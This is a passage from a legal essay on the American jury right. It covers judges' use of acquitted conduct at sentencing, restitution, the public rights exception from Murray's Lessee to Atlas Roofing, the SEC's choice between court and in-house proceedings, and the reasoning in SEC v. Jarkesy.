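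Opponents reply that jurors can reject an accusation only by acquitting. If a judge can still count the accusation at sentencing under a lower standard of proof, prosecutors risk little by adding weak charges, and defendants gain little by defeating them. Man, Klein-Evans and Hartman (2026) argued in *Brief of 18 Former Federal Judges as Amici Curiae* that using acquitted, dismissed and uncharged conduct can make a jury "utterly irrelevant". *Pharms v. United States*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that this practice weakens the legitimacy that ordinary citizens lend to criminal justice.

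Under the Court's existing test, the defenders have the stronger legal case because the finding does not change any statutory limit. That is also a reason to doubt the test, since a defendant who wins an acquittal has used the jury right as fully as anyone can and may still get no benefit from it.

The Court came closer to taking up the question in 2023, in Dayonta McClinton's case. A jury had convicted him of robbing a pharmacy but acquitted him of charges over the shooting of a fellow robber. The judge found that he had probably fired the shot and sentenced him to 19 years. The sentencing range for the robbery alone would have been about five to six years. The Court refused to hear his appeal. According to *Supreme Court Pass On Acquitted Conduct Review* (2023), a notice for federal public defenders, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett cautioned against misreading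 the refusal and said basing sentences on acquitted conduct raised important questions. Kavanaugh, Gorsuch and Barrett preferred to wait for the Sentencing Commission, which was considering a change.

### The Commission's amendment and the 2026 petitions

The Commission voted for that change in April 2024, and it took effect on 1 November. Relevant conduct no longer includes conduct for which a federal court acquitted the defendant, unless it also helps to establish the crime of conviction. In a case like Vernon Watts's, a judge would now have to decide whether keeping guns near the drugs was part of the drug offence itself. If it was not, the two extra levels would not apply.

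The amendment does not cover acquittals in state courts, or charges that prosecutors dropped or never brought. The Commission did not make it retroactive, so it did not help people already serving sentences lengthened by acquitted conduct. It also governs only the calculation of the guideline range. A judge may still consider acquitted conduct when choosing the final sentence, because Congress has placed no limit on the information about an offender that a court may consider. An appeals court relied on *Watts* for this point after the amendment, according to Casemine, a legal research site. The Commission also has no authority over state courts, where most American criminal cases take place. McClinton's lawyer made that objection to Law360, a legal news service, and credited it to Alito.

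Some states had already gone further. Michigan's supreme court barred the use of acquitted conduct at sentencing in *People v. Beck* (2019). The trial judge had given Beck a much longer sentence for a gun crime because he thought Beck had committed a murder that the jury had acquitted him of. New Jersey's supreme court imposed a similar ban in 2021.

In 2026, Keith Pharms and Rami Ghanem asked the US Supreme Court to settle the constitutional question. A federal judge in Georgia had sentenced Pharms in December 2024, seven weeks after the amendment took effect. According to the Cato Institute, the judge treated him as having used a firearm despite the jury's contrary finding, which raised the sentence he could receive by at least four and a half years. His petition concerned only acquitted conduct. His lawyers wrote in *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) that the government conceded that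 federal appeals courts and state supreme courts were divided over the practice.

A jury convicted Ghanem, an arms dealer, of conspiring to deal in anti-aircraft missiles, but an appeals court threw out that conviction because of a faulty instruction about where prosecutors could try him. When the trial judge sentenced him for the crimes he had admitted, the judge again counted the missile dealings and went 22 years above the guideline range. SCOTUSblog's *Ghanem v. United States* summarises his question as whether judges may increase punishment for any conduct, "uncharged, dismissed, or acquitted", that no jury found and the defendant did not admit. A ruling for Pharms could have covered only acquitted conduct, but a ruling for Ghanem would have undone much of *Booker*'s remedy.

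There were signs of interest in both cases. The government at first declined to answer Ghanem's petition, but the docket in the Supreme Court's *Rami Ghanem, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that the Court then asked it to respond. Law professors, defence lawyers and former judges supported both men. The justices considered Pharms's petition at their conference of 18 June and denied it in the Court's *Order List* (2026) of 22 June. They denied Ghanem's in the *Order List* (2026) of 29 June. No justice commented on either.

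The Court's refusal to hear *Pharms* did not decide the legal question, but it left *Watts* in force. The Court needs only four votes to accept a case, so at least one of the four justices who had expressed concern in 2023 must have voted against hearing this one. The Court gave no explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the amendment satisfied that justice or the case had some defect.

### Restitution

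Restitution is money that a criminal court orders an offender to pay a victim. Judges generally decide how much the victim lost, by a preponderance of the evidence. Many lower courts have reasoned that juries need not decide the amount because restitution compensates the victim and does not punish the offender. They have also reasoned that restitution has no statutory maximum to exceed, because the law requires payment of the full loss.

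Gorsuch disputed both in *Hester v. United States* (2019), where he and Sotomayor dissented from the Court's refusal to hear the case. He said the argument about maximums failed under *Blakely*, because if a judge cannot order any payment without first finding a loss, the verdict alone allows none. He also cited an old English statute under which courts could return stolen goods to their owner only if the indictment named the goods and a jury found they were stolen. Alito replied that Gorsuch's argument depended on *Apprendi* and *Booker*. He thought those cases were a questionable reading of the Sixth Amendment's original meaning and said the Court should not extend them further.

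The Court again declined to take up the restitution question in *Rimlawi v. United States* (2025). Gorsuch again dissented, urging the Court to take it up soon. A jury had convicted Michael Rimlawi, a Dallas surgeon, over kickbacks from a hospital, and the trial judge had calculated the restitution.

The Court removed one of the two obstacles in January 2026, when it decided *Ellingburg v. United States*. Holsey Ellingburg had robbed a bank before Congress passed the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996, and the government relied on that law to collect restitution from him for longer than the earlier law allowed. The Constitution's Ex Post Facto Clause forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The clause protected Ellingburg only if restitution was punishment, and the Court held that it was. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, the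 holding is limited to that clause.

The ruling did not settle whether a judge or a jury must find the victim's loss. But courts will now find it harder to defend findings by judges on the ground that restitution only compensates. The argument about maximums remains, but it looks weak after *Southern Union*, where the possible fine also grew with each additional day of violation proved. If the Court extended *Apprendi* to restitution, juries would have to calculate losses in fraud cases, a task for which Breyer, in *Booker*, had thought them poorly suited.

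### Who interprets the guidelines, and how many jurors sit

A pending case, *Beaird v. United States*, concerns what the guidelines mean. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The guidelines set a higher range for a gun with a "large capacity magazine" but do not define the phrase. The Commission's commentary, a set of notes published with the guidelines, defines it as a magazine that accepts more than 15 rounds. That definition raised Beaird's range from 51–63 months to 63–78 months, and Oyez reports that he received a 72-month sentence.

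Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), courts must follow the commentary to the sentencing guidelines unless it conflicts with the guideline or with other law. But in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rules only if a rule remains truly ambiguous after they try to interpret it themselves. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether *Kisor* changed *Stinson*. Judges have good reason to be cautious about commentary that lengthens sentences, because Congress has a chance to reject new guidelines before they take effect, but not new commentary.

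Sauer, Duva and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur*, agreed with Beaird that the judgment against him should be set aside, so the Court appointed another lawyer to defend *Stinson*. At the argument on 13 October 2026, some justices worried that thousands of prisoners would seek new sentences if Beaird won, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Gorsuch instead feared that keeping *Stinson* deference would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent rulings against deferring to agencies, according to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* The Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* (2026) listed no opinion in Beaird's case as of 9 November. A victory for him would give judges more say over what counts as a large magazine, but would not send the question to a jury.

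The Court has also agreed to decide how many people a criminal jury needs. In *Kian v. Florida*, a chiropractor convicted of practising with a suspended licence argues that his six-person jury was too small (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). The Court had not yet heard argument on 9 November, when it agreed to let the federal government take part (Law360, *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*).

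## How agencies gained the power to fine without a jury, 1856 to 2015

Many federal agencies can fine people without a jury because of the public rights exception. The exception began with a case about a customs official who owed the Treasury more than a million dollars.

### From customs debts to injured dockworkers

Samuel Swartwout collected customs duties at the port of New York for eight years, until 1838. Treasury auditors then found that he owed the government $1,374,119.65. Under an 1820 law, a Treasury official issued a distress warrant, an order to seize a debtor's property without suing him first. A federal marshal then sold Swartwout's land in New Jersey. Rival claimants to the land argued that the sale was void because only judges could decide whether Swartwout owed the money.

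The Supreme Court upheld the sale in *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856). Justice Benjamin Curtis accepted that auditors find facts and apply the law to them, but pointed out that many other officials do the same. English kings had always used quick methods to collect money from their revenue officers, and American states and the early Congress had copied these methods. The 1820 law let a collector contest the debt in court if he gave security for it. Curtis held that Congress could have refused even this, because nobody can sue the government without its consent.

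Curtis then wrote that Congress could not take away from the courts a matter that was by nature a suit at common law, in equity or in admiralty. But Congress could choose whether to send the courts some matters "involving public rights," such as land claims in territory that the United States had acquired from another country. He did not define public rights, and because nobody was facing a fine, he did not need to discuss whether a fine required a jury. By 1909, the Court had relied on similar reasoning to let officials fine a shipping company for bringing immigrants into the country unlawfully.

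*Crowell v. Benson* (1932) described the exception more fully. A federal law required employers to compensate injured maritime workers, whoever was at fault, and officials called deputy commissioners decided the claims. One ordered Benson to compensate a man named Knudsen. The Court distinguished disputes between the government and people subject to its authority from disputes over "the liability of one individual to another". Benson's case was of the second kind, so it fell outside the exception. Congress could decide who heard disputes involving the government, and the Court gave commerce, taxation, immigration, public health and pensions as familiar examples.

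Although Knudsen's claim against Benson was a private one, a deputy commissioner could find most of the facts, because maritime cases did not require a jury and judges in those cases had long used assistants to work out damages. But the law applied only if Knudsen was Benson's employee and the injury happened on navigable waters, and the Court held that a judge had to decide both questions afresh. The trial judge had done this for the employment question and blocked the award, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

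### The reasoning in Atlas Roofing

In 1970, a Senate committee reported that industrial accidents were killing 14,500 Americans a year. Workers or their families could sue a negligent employer, but Congress concluded that these suits did not protect workers well enough. The Occupational Safety and Health Act therefore required employers to meet federal safety standards even if no one had been hurt. Inspectors could order an employer to remove a hazard and could propose a fine of up to $1,000 for a serious violation, or $10,000 for a wilful or repeated one.

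An employer who objected got a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Labor Department had to prove the violation, and a separate three-member commission could review the decision. Courts of appeals had to defer to the findings of fact, as they did to the SEC's.

Two employers challenged this system after workers had died. The commission had fined Frank Irey's company $5,000 for not supporting the sides of a trench and Atlas Roofing $600 for using a roof-opening cover that could slip. Both companies argued that a government demand for a fine is a suit for money, a classic suit at common law, and that a jury therefore had to decide whether they had broken the rules.

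All eight justices who took part in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) ruled against them. Justice Byron White's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The Seventh Amendment "preserved" juries in suits at common law. It did not require them in places that had always worked without them, such as courts of equity and admiralty.
2. Whether a jury found a fact therefore depended largely on which court heard the case. If a buyer sued for damages over a broken contract, a jury decided whether the seller had broken it. If the buyer instead wanted an order forcing the seller to perform the contract, a judge in equity decided the same question alone.
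3. Courts of equity generally took cases for which courts of law had no adequate remedy. Congress had likewise found the existing remedies for unsafe workplaces inadequate, so it could create a new duty, a new penalty and a new place to enforce them.
4. Congress has this power when "public rights" are at stake, for example when the government acts as sovereign to enforce a valid statute. Wholly private disputes over injuries, contracts and property are different.
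5. A jury would be incompatible with an agency hearing. Congress can therefore leave juries out of such hearings, even if the same claim would need one in court.

The employers objected that the earlier cases concerned taxes, imports and immigration, areas where a government's survival may depend on quick enforcement. White conceded that this had "some force" but answered that the Court had never limited the exception to such areas. *Crowell*'s list, for instance, had included interstate commerce, the power Congress had used to pass the 1970 Act.

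The employers also warned that Congress could destroy the right to a civil jury by sending every case to an agency. White replied that Congress could not do this with private disputes, and that it could not withhold a jury if it sent a claim to an ordinary court. These limits do little for people the government wants to punish, since the government is a party to every such case.

The comparison with equity is also weaker than White suggested. Judges often found facts without a jury, but courts of equity refused to enforce penalties, as the Court noted ten years later. A footnote contains a better argument. The Court's earlier cases would not have required a jury even if Congress had called these fines criminal, so it would be odd to require one because Congress chose a milder label. But that argument depends on the fines being small, so it would not justify a penalty of many millions.

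Later disputes were about how broadly to read the decision. Some passages can be read to mean that an agency may hear any case in which the government enforces a valid statute, which would allow Congress to let agencies fine people for fraud. Elsewhere, the Court emphasized that the 1970 Act had created a claim "unknown to the common law". If the decision covered only new claims of that kind, Congress could not let agencies impose fines for fraud, because courts of law had heard fraud claims for centuries. The Court later chose a narrow reading in *Jarkesy*.

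### Tull and Granfinanciera

*Tull v. United States* (1987) settled a question White had left open, whether the government needed a jury when it sued for a fine in court. Tull, a property developer, had put fill on land on Chincoteague Island, Virginia, and the government sought almost $22.9 million in penalties under the Clean Water Act. Tull admitted that he had no permit but denied that the land was wetland, and the experts disagreed about what the land was made of. The trial judge refused his request for a jury, held a 15-day trial and fined him $325,000, most of it suspended on condition that he restore a waterway.

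The Supreme Court looked first for a similar claim in eighteenth-century England. Tull compared the case to an action in debt, which the Crown had used to collect penalties in courts of law. The government compared it to a public nuisance action, because courts of equity could order someone to stop polluting. Justice William Brennan thought both comparisons reasonable and relied on the remedy, which he considered more important. The Act's penalties were meant to punish and deter, and the trial judge had fined Tull $35,000 over land on which he had made no profit. Historically, only courts of law imposed such punishment, so Tull was entitled to a jury.

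Justice Scalia agreed, but objected to letting a judge set the amount after a jury had decided liability. He had never seen a civil case divided that way. He argued that if the government wanted the lower civil standard of proof, it should also have to accept an amount chosen by "12 private citizens".

*Tull* left *Atlas Roofing* in place, since the Court treated agency hearings separately in a footnote. Under the two decisions, someone facing a federal fine had a right to a jury if the government sued in court, but might not have one if an agency heard the case.

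*Granfinanciera, S. A. v. Nordberg* (1989) limited Congress's power to move a claim out of court. The trustee of a bankrupt company sued two firms, alleging that they had received $1.7 million from the company's predecessor without giving fair value in return. Congress had classed such suits as "core proceedings", which bankruptcy judges, who do not have life tenure, could decide. The bankruptcy judge refused the firms a jury and ordered them to pay $1.68 million.

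The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Brennan found that English courts of law had heard similar suits in the eighteenth century, and that the trustee wanted a definite sum of money, a legal remedy. He also thought the claim was a private right, much like a contract claim the company might have brought before it went bankrupt. Congress could not remove the right to a jury by giving an old claim a new label and sending it to a specialised court. White, who had written *Atlas Roofing*, dissented.

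But Brennan also widened the exception by saying that a dispute between private parties could involve public rights if it was closely tied to a federal regulatory programme. He also said that if Congress may send a claim to an agency or another tribunal without a life-tenured judge, the Seventh Amendment does not separately require a jury. If the claim must stay in an Article III court and is legal in nature, either side can demand one.

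These cases set a two-part test for whether a claim is legal in nature. A court asks whether the claim resembles one that English courts of law heard in the eighteenth century, and whether the remedy is one that those courts gave, with more weight on the remedy. If the test indicates a right to a jury, the court must still decide whether the public rights exception applies.

The test clearly called for a jury when an agency wanted to fine someone for fraud, because the fine was a punishment and fraud was an old claim. The exception was harder to apply. *Atlas Roofing* favoured the agency, since the government was enforcing a statute, but *Granfinanciera* suggested that a new statute might not be enough to take an old claim away from juries.

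### Why Congress preferred agencies

The number of cases was one reason to use agencies. In fiscal year 1931, the deputy commissioners in the system that *Crowell* upheld disposed of 30,489 injury cases, many of them minor. The Court thought Congress wanted a "prompt, continuous, expert and inexpensive method" for handling them. In *Atlas Roofing*, White wrote that Congress did not have to "choke the already crowded federal courts" with new kinds of cases. Cost also mattered, especially when the penalty was small. A jury trial over Atlas Roofing's $600 fine would almost certainly have cost the government more than it could collect.

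Another reason to use a commission instead of juries was that the questions were technical. Whether a trench is safe depends on the soil, the slope and the supports, and the 1970 Act required commissioners to have relevant training, education or experience. A commission that reviews cases from the whole country can also set one standard for trenches, while two juries might disagree about identical trenches.

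The argument from volume is weaker than the caseload figures suggest, because most claims never needed a contested hearing. The deputy commissioners held only 1,217 hearings in 1931, and just 102 challenges to their orders were pending in federal trial courts at the end of that year. The argument from expertise is convincing for trench safety but less so for fraud. Fraud cases often require deciding whether someone lied, which juries do regularly.

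### How the SEC gained a choice of forum

Congress created the SEC in 1934 but did not let it impose fines in-house until 1990. When Congress authorised fines for insider trading in 1984, the SEC had to ask a federal court for them. The 1990 law let the SEC use its own proceedings to fine brokers, investment advisers and others registered with it. According to *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (Velikonja 2017), the SEC still had to sue in court to fine executives for accounting fraud, traders for insider trading and most people who ran Ponzi schemes.

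The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, removed that restriction and let the SEC seek a fine from anyone in either forum. When the SEC chose the forum for a case, it also decided whether the accused could ask for a jury.

The SEC was slow to use its new power. In August 2013, it won a jury trial against Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman Sachs trader accused of misleading investors in mortgage securities. Then it lost an insider-trading trial against the billionaire Mark Cuban. Between October 2013 and the end of January 2014, by Velikonja's count, it lost to nine of the fourteen defendants it took to trial. Around the same time, its enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, announced that more cases would go in-house. Another SEC official called in-house proceedings "the new normal", according to the National Law Review.

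The SEC's losing streak in front of juries was short. From February 2014 to February 2016, it lost at trial against only three of 35 defendants. But the timing made it look as if the agency was avoiding juries because it kept losing. The SEC said it used in-house proceedings because they were more efficient, according to *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). Critics replied that the hearings moved too quickly for defendants to prepare and that the SEC paid both the prosecutors and the judges. *Fair or Foul?* (Grundfest, 2016) lists both complaints among many others.

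The best evidence about the SEC's motives comes from *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings* (Choi and Pritchard, 2017), a study of its cases against public companies. The study concluded that the SEC's choices were consistent with trying to win large penalties and favourable publicity while spending its limited budget carefully. In-house proceedings also seemed to let it pursue more public companies, though the study could not measure whether this deterred wrongdoing. These findings support the SEC's claim about efficiency but do not answer the complaint about fairness. A hearing may be cheaper for the agency partly because the defendant has fewer ways to challenge the evidence.

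Velikonja found that the SEC's shift to in-house cases was smaller than the controversy suggested. Contested in-house cases became more common after 2010 but remained rare, and about half of the increase came from cases that the SEC could have brought in-house under the old law. Settlements moved in-house in larger numbers, where they need approval only from the commissioners and not from a judge, as they would in court.

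### What the win rates can show

In October 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had won 90% of its in-house trials in fiscal year 2012 and all of them in 2013, compared with 75% and 63% of its trials in court. Defendants cited these figures in lawsuits, and members of Congress introduced two bills that relied on them. Justice Gorsuch later quoted similar rates in *Jarkesy*, 90% in-house and 69% in court.

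The choice of which cases go where could produce that gap on its own. Suppose the SEC has 80 simple cases, of which it would win 95% anywhere, and 70 difficult ones, of which it would win 60% anywhere. It sends most of the simple cases in-house and most of the difficult ones to court:

| | Won in-house | Won in court |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 57 of 60 | 19 of 20 |
| Difficult cases | 6 of 10 | 36 of 60 |
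| All cases | 63 of 70 (90%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |

There is good evidence that the SEC's cases did differ in this way. Velikonja studied the SEC's enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants from fiscal years 2007 to 2015 and found that, in either forum, it was much less likely to win insider-trading and accounting-fraud cases than other cases. It usually took these cases to court. In an Emory University thesis, Zheng found that more material cases, broadly those that matter more to investors, were about 30% more likely to go to court.

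Velikonja also criticised the newspaper for leaving out summary judgments, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. Judges resolve most contested SEC cases this way, and she could reproduce the newspaper's figures only by excluding those cases. With summary judgments included, the SEC won 88% of its cases in court and 90% in-house. This similarity largely refutes the claim that the raw win rates prove bias. The SEC's inspector general also looked for bias among the administrative law judges and reported in 2015 that there was no evidence of it.

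But similar win rates do not prove that the forums were equally fair. The *Journal* had accused the SEC of steering its weaker cases in-house. If the SEC won those as often as its cases in court, that would suggest the in-house forum favoured it. Settlements also complicate the comparison, because defendants who expect to lose in-house may settle cases they would have fought before a jury. Velikonja herself concluded that the available records were not enough to determine how the choice of forum affected results. A convincing test would require similar cases to be assigned to each forum at random, as the Boston courthouse assigned defendants to judges, but the SEC chose the forum itself.

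## SEC v. Jarkesy, 2013 to 2024

Before the Supreme Court considered whether people facing SEC fines could have a jury, it decided two disputes about the officials who heard their cases. The agencies involved lost both, but neither decision gave anyone a jury trial.

### Lucia, Axon and Cochran

An SEC administrative law judge found that Raymond Lucia had misled prospective clients when promoting his "Buckets of Money" retirement strategy. The judge imposed $300,000 in penalties and barred him from the investment industry for life. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's judges were officers of the United States because of their power over hearings. The Constitution allows only the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, but SEC staff had appointed this judge. Lucia was therefore entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly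 appointed judge.

The SEC could comply without changing much. Its commissioners, who together count as the head of a department, took responsibility for the appointments and offered new hearings to people with pending cases. Judges appointed by the commissioners are no more independent of them than judges appointed by their staff, and the new hearings still had no juries.

In April 2023 the Court decided *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* and *SEC v. Cochran* together. Both concerned when a party could challenge an agency proceeding in court. An SEC judge had fined Michelle Cochran, an accountant, over her audits, and after *Lucia* she faced a second hearing. She argued that the new judge would also hold office unlawfully, because the law gave the President too little power to remove agency judges. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, raised the same objection when the Federal Trade Commission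 challenged its purchase of a competitor.

The agencies argued that both had to finish their hearings before appealing, but all nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the alleged injury was having to go through an unlawful hearing at all, which no later appeal could undo. Defendants can now take such objections to a trial court while the agency's case is still under way, sometimes years earlier than before. The Court did not decide whether the objections were right.

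George Jarkesy had tried the same route in 2014 and failed. Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that he had to face the SEC's case first, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-John Thomas hedge fund manager loses bid to toss SEC case* (2014). The appeals court there agreed, according to Midpage's case summary, *Jarkesy v. SEC*.

### Seven years inside the SEC

Jarkesy was a hedge fund manager in Houston and a radio talk show host. From 2007 to 2010, he raised about $24 million from some 120 investors for two funds. In March 2013, the SEC charged him and his firm with fraud and chose to hear the case in-house (SEC, 2013).

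The SEC found in *In the Matter of John Thomas Capital Management Group LLC* (2020) that Jarkesy's newsletters named KPMG, a large international accounting firm, as the funds' auditor and Deutsche Bank as their prime broker, the bank that provides a fund with trading services. KPMG never audited the funds, and they never had a prime brokerage account with Deutsche Bank. When the bank discovered its name in an offering document, it demanded that Jarkesy remove it. He did, but kept naming the bank in newsletters.

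He also told investors that the first fund would put half its capital into life insurance policies to protect against losses on riskier investments. The actual share was 10% at the end of 2008 and 19% at the end of 2010. The commissioners also found that he had overvalued the funds' holdings, which increased his firm's fees. Jurors could have decided without help whether KPMG was the auditor, though they might have needed help with the valuations.

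Carol Fox Foelak, an SEC administrative law judge, heard thirteen witnesses over twelve days in early 2014. She found against Jarkesy and his firm by a preponderance of the evidence and imposed a $450,000 penalty (*In the Matter of John Thomas Capital Management Group LLC*, 2014). She rejected his demand for a jury, citing *Atlas Roofing*.

Jarkesy complained that he had too little time to prepare. The SEC had given him 700 gigabytes of documents, which his lawyers said would take two people four decades to read. The commissioners reasonably replied that he could search the files electronically and that Foelak had twice postponed the hearing at his request. But, as Justice Gorsuch later noted, Foelak then got six more months to write her decision because of the size and complexity of the case.

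Jarkesy appealed to the commissioners in November 2014, and they ruled in September 2020. They repeatedly extended their own deadline, as the docket, the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-15255*, shows. *Lucia* accounts for some of the delay. In August 2018, the commissioners offered Jarkesy a new hearing before another judge, but he declined it, gave up his objection to Foelak's appointment and asked them to decide on the existing record. But the appeal had been pending for almost four years by then, and the commissioners took nearly eighteen more months to rule after the last brief arrived in March 2019.

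The SEC commissioners reduced the penalty to $300,000, with the maximum of $150,000 for misleading investors and the same amount for overvaluing the funds. They dropped a third penalty that Foelak had imposed over Jarkesy's relationship with a brokerage. They also barred him from the securities industry and ordered his firm to give up about $685,000 in fees. They rejected his demand for a jury, again because of *Atlas Roofing*, which they had no power to overrule.

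While the case was before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) told the judges about a lapse at the SEC. Support staff in the Division of Enforcement had opened memos in which lawyers advised the commissioners on how to decide cases. Gorsuch wrote that enforcement staff, including a supervisor in the office prosecuting Jarkesy, had opened memos about his appeal. A court would be very unlikely to let one side read the judge's notes, though Gorsuch did not say that the access had affected the result.

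### Three grounds in the Fifth Circuit

The Fifth Circuit threw out the SEC's order in May 2022 by a vote of two to one, finding three constitutional violations (Stebbins, Edwards and Blask, *The Jarkesy Decision and Ramifications for Administrative Proceedings*, 2022).

The Fifth Circuit held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury because the SEC's claim resembled an action in debt, the old suit for collecting penalties. It also held that Congress had given the SEC legislative power by letting it choose between court and its own tribunal without guidance on how to choose. The commissioners had answered this objection in 2020, writing that choosing where to bring a case is part of enforcing the law, like a prosecutor's decision about whom to charge and with what. Their argument seems stronger, since prosecutors routinely make comparable choices and these are not considered legislation.

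The remaining ground concerned the power to remove the SEC's judges. The SEC can dismiss one only if a separate board finds good cause, and the President can dismiss the board's members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. That holding is in tension with Gorsuch's complaint that agency judges are too close to the agency, because making the judges easier to dismiss would make them less independent when they hear a case the government has brought.

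The full Fifth Circuit voted ten to six not to rehear the case, according to Midpage. The dissent from that refusal, in *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022), rejected all three holdings.

### Roberts's opinion

The Supreme Court affirmed on 27 June 2024, by six votes to three, relying only on the right to a jury. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in *SEC v. Jarkesy* begins with the remedy, which he considered "all but dispositive". As in *Tull*, the test was whether the money was meant to punish.

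Roberts gave three reasons for calling the SEC's fines punishment. First, when deciding whether to impose one, the SEC considers factors such as whether the defendant acted deliberately, has broken the law before or needs deterring. Second, the maximum fine has three tiers, and the higher two depend on fraud or recklessness, not simply on how much investors lost. Third, the SEC does not have to give the money to victims. The commissioners had ordered that Jarkesy's penalty go into a fund for his investors, but they could have kept it for the government, so compensation did not justify the fine.

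Roberts then compared securities fraud with common-law fraud. Both forbid people to misrepresent or conceal important facts. Congress had used "fraud" and other established legal terms in the securities statutes, and courts often rely on the older law to interpret them. Roberts acknowledged some differences. For example, the SEC need not prove that anyone lost money, and common-law fraud traditionally required stronger proof than a preponderance of the evidence. But he thought the two were similar enough to confirm that the claim was legal in nature.

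Because the SEC had used its own tribunal, Roberts also had to decide whether the public rights exception applied. He presumed that a claim resembling a common-law suit involves private rights and therefore belongs in an Article III court. The exception covers certain areas that the other branches historically controlled, including tax collection, customs, immigration, public lands, relations with Indian tribes and government benefits. He did not claim the list was complete, and he declined to define a public right.

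The SEC argued that *Granfinanciera*, the bankruptcy case, was different because the government had not been a party. Roberts replied that the substance of a claim matters, not who brings it. The SEC was regulating dealings between private people in a market that already existed, and he called its case "a common law suit in all but name". Courts were also able to handle such cases, since the SEC still brought some of them there.

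Roberts wrote that the workplace safety rules in *Atlas Roofing* borrowed nothing from the common law and resembled a building code. A trench wall could stand at 90 degrees in solid rock but had to slope at 63 degrees in compacted angular gravel and 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. He therefore confined the 1977 decision to new claims with no common-law source, which did not include fraud. He also called its definition of public rights circular, because it said that the public rights exception applied when the government sued to enforce public rights. But he did not overrule the decision, and he did not decide whether *Tull* and *Granfinanciera* had already done so, as Jarkesy argued.

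### Gorsuch and Sotomayor

Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion and wrote a concurrence, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined. Gorsuch argued that two other parts of the Constitution required the same result: Article III, which entitled Jarkesy to a judge with life tenure, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which entitled him to the ordinary procedures of a court. On this view, the SEC could not fix the problem by adding juries to its own hearings.

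Gorsuch would apply the public rights exception only to types of cases that officials had decided without courts since before the country's founding. He also cited a 1941 report in which a government committee on agency procedure recommended that anyone an agency fined should at least be able to get a de novo trial in federal court, to remove doubts about whether such fines were constitutional.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, based her dissent mainly on precedent. She argued that the Court had consistently held that Congress can give a case to an agency when the government sues as sovereign to enforce a statute. She pointed out that *Tull* began in court and that *Granfinanciera* was a dispute between private parties. In *Granfinanciera*, the Court had also said that Congress could replace a common-law claim with a statutory one that carried no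 jury right, if the new claim belonged to the government.

Sotomayor has the stronger case on precedent. Roberts could quote *Granfinanciera* against relabelling old claims, but its reasoning treats government suits separately, and he gave that distinction little attention. His argument is more convincing on the purpose of the jury right. People in 1791 wanted juries largely as protection against the government, so it would be strange if the right were weakest when the government sought the money.

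Sotomayor also argued that Congress had relied on the earlier cases when it passed more than 200 statutes letting at least two dozen agencies impose civil penalties. Some agencies, including the SEC and the Environmental Protection Agency, could go to court instead, but others, including the Department of Agriculture and the commissions that handle workplace safety, mine safety and energy, could seek penalties only in-house. If the ruling reached those agencies, she wrote, the majority's only answer was "tough luck; get a new statute from Congress". Roberts replied that long practice matters less when individual rights are at stake, because people who did not object in the past cannot give up the rights of those who come later.

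### Is resemblance to the common law a workable test?

The test has to separate *Jarkesy* from *Atlas Roofing*, which are otherwise very similar:

| Case | Who brought the claim | Who could hear it | Was the money a punishment? | Older claim it resembled | Right to a jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas Roofing* (1977) | Government | Agency only | Yes | None, in the Court's view | No |
| *Tull* (1987) | Government | Court | Yes | Debt or public nuisance | Yes |
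| *Granfinanciera* (1989) | Bankruptcy trustee | Bankruptcy judge | No | Recovery of a fraudulent transfer | Yes |
| *Jarkesy* (2024) | Government | Agency or court | Yes | Fraud | Yes |

Sotomayor saw a contradiction, because if a punitive fine is almost enough to require a jury, Atlas Roofing should have had one too. Roberts's two steps can be reconciled, since the fine shows that a court would need a jury, and the resemblance to an old claim shows that Congress cannot take the case away from the courts. But he mentioned the fine again when he rejected the public rights exception, so it is unclear how much a fine counts when the resemblance is weak.

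Sotomayor also argued that the safety law was as close to negligence as securities fraud is to common-law fraud. In both cases, people could already sue over a harm, and Congress allowed fines even when nobody had suffered it. Roberts's answer depends on how specific the rules are, but many securities rules are as detailed as a building code. Investment advisers, for example, must meet a list of requirements for notices and account statements before they can hold clients' money. The SEC issued those requirements under the same antifraud section that it accused Jarkesy of breaking. An adviser who lies about the auditor has a right to a jury, but it is unclear from the opinion whether one who fails to arrange the required statements does too.

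The three fraud provisions in the case match common-law fraud less closely than Roberts suggested. As the commissioners explained in 2020, negligence is enough to violate two of them, whereas common-law fraud normally required a lie or at least reckless indifference to the truth. The commissioners found that Jarkesy had been at least reckless, so the difference did not affect him. Roberts did not discuss it, though it could matter to someone who made a careless mistake.

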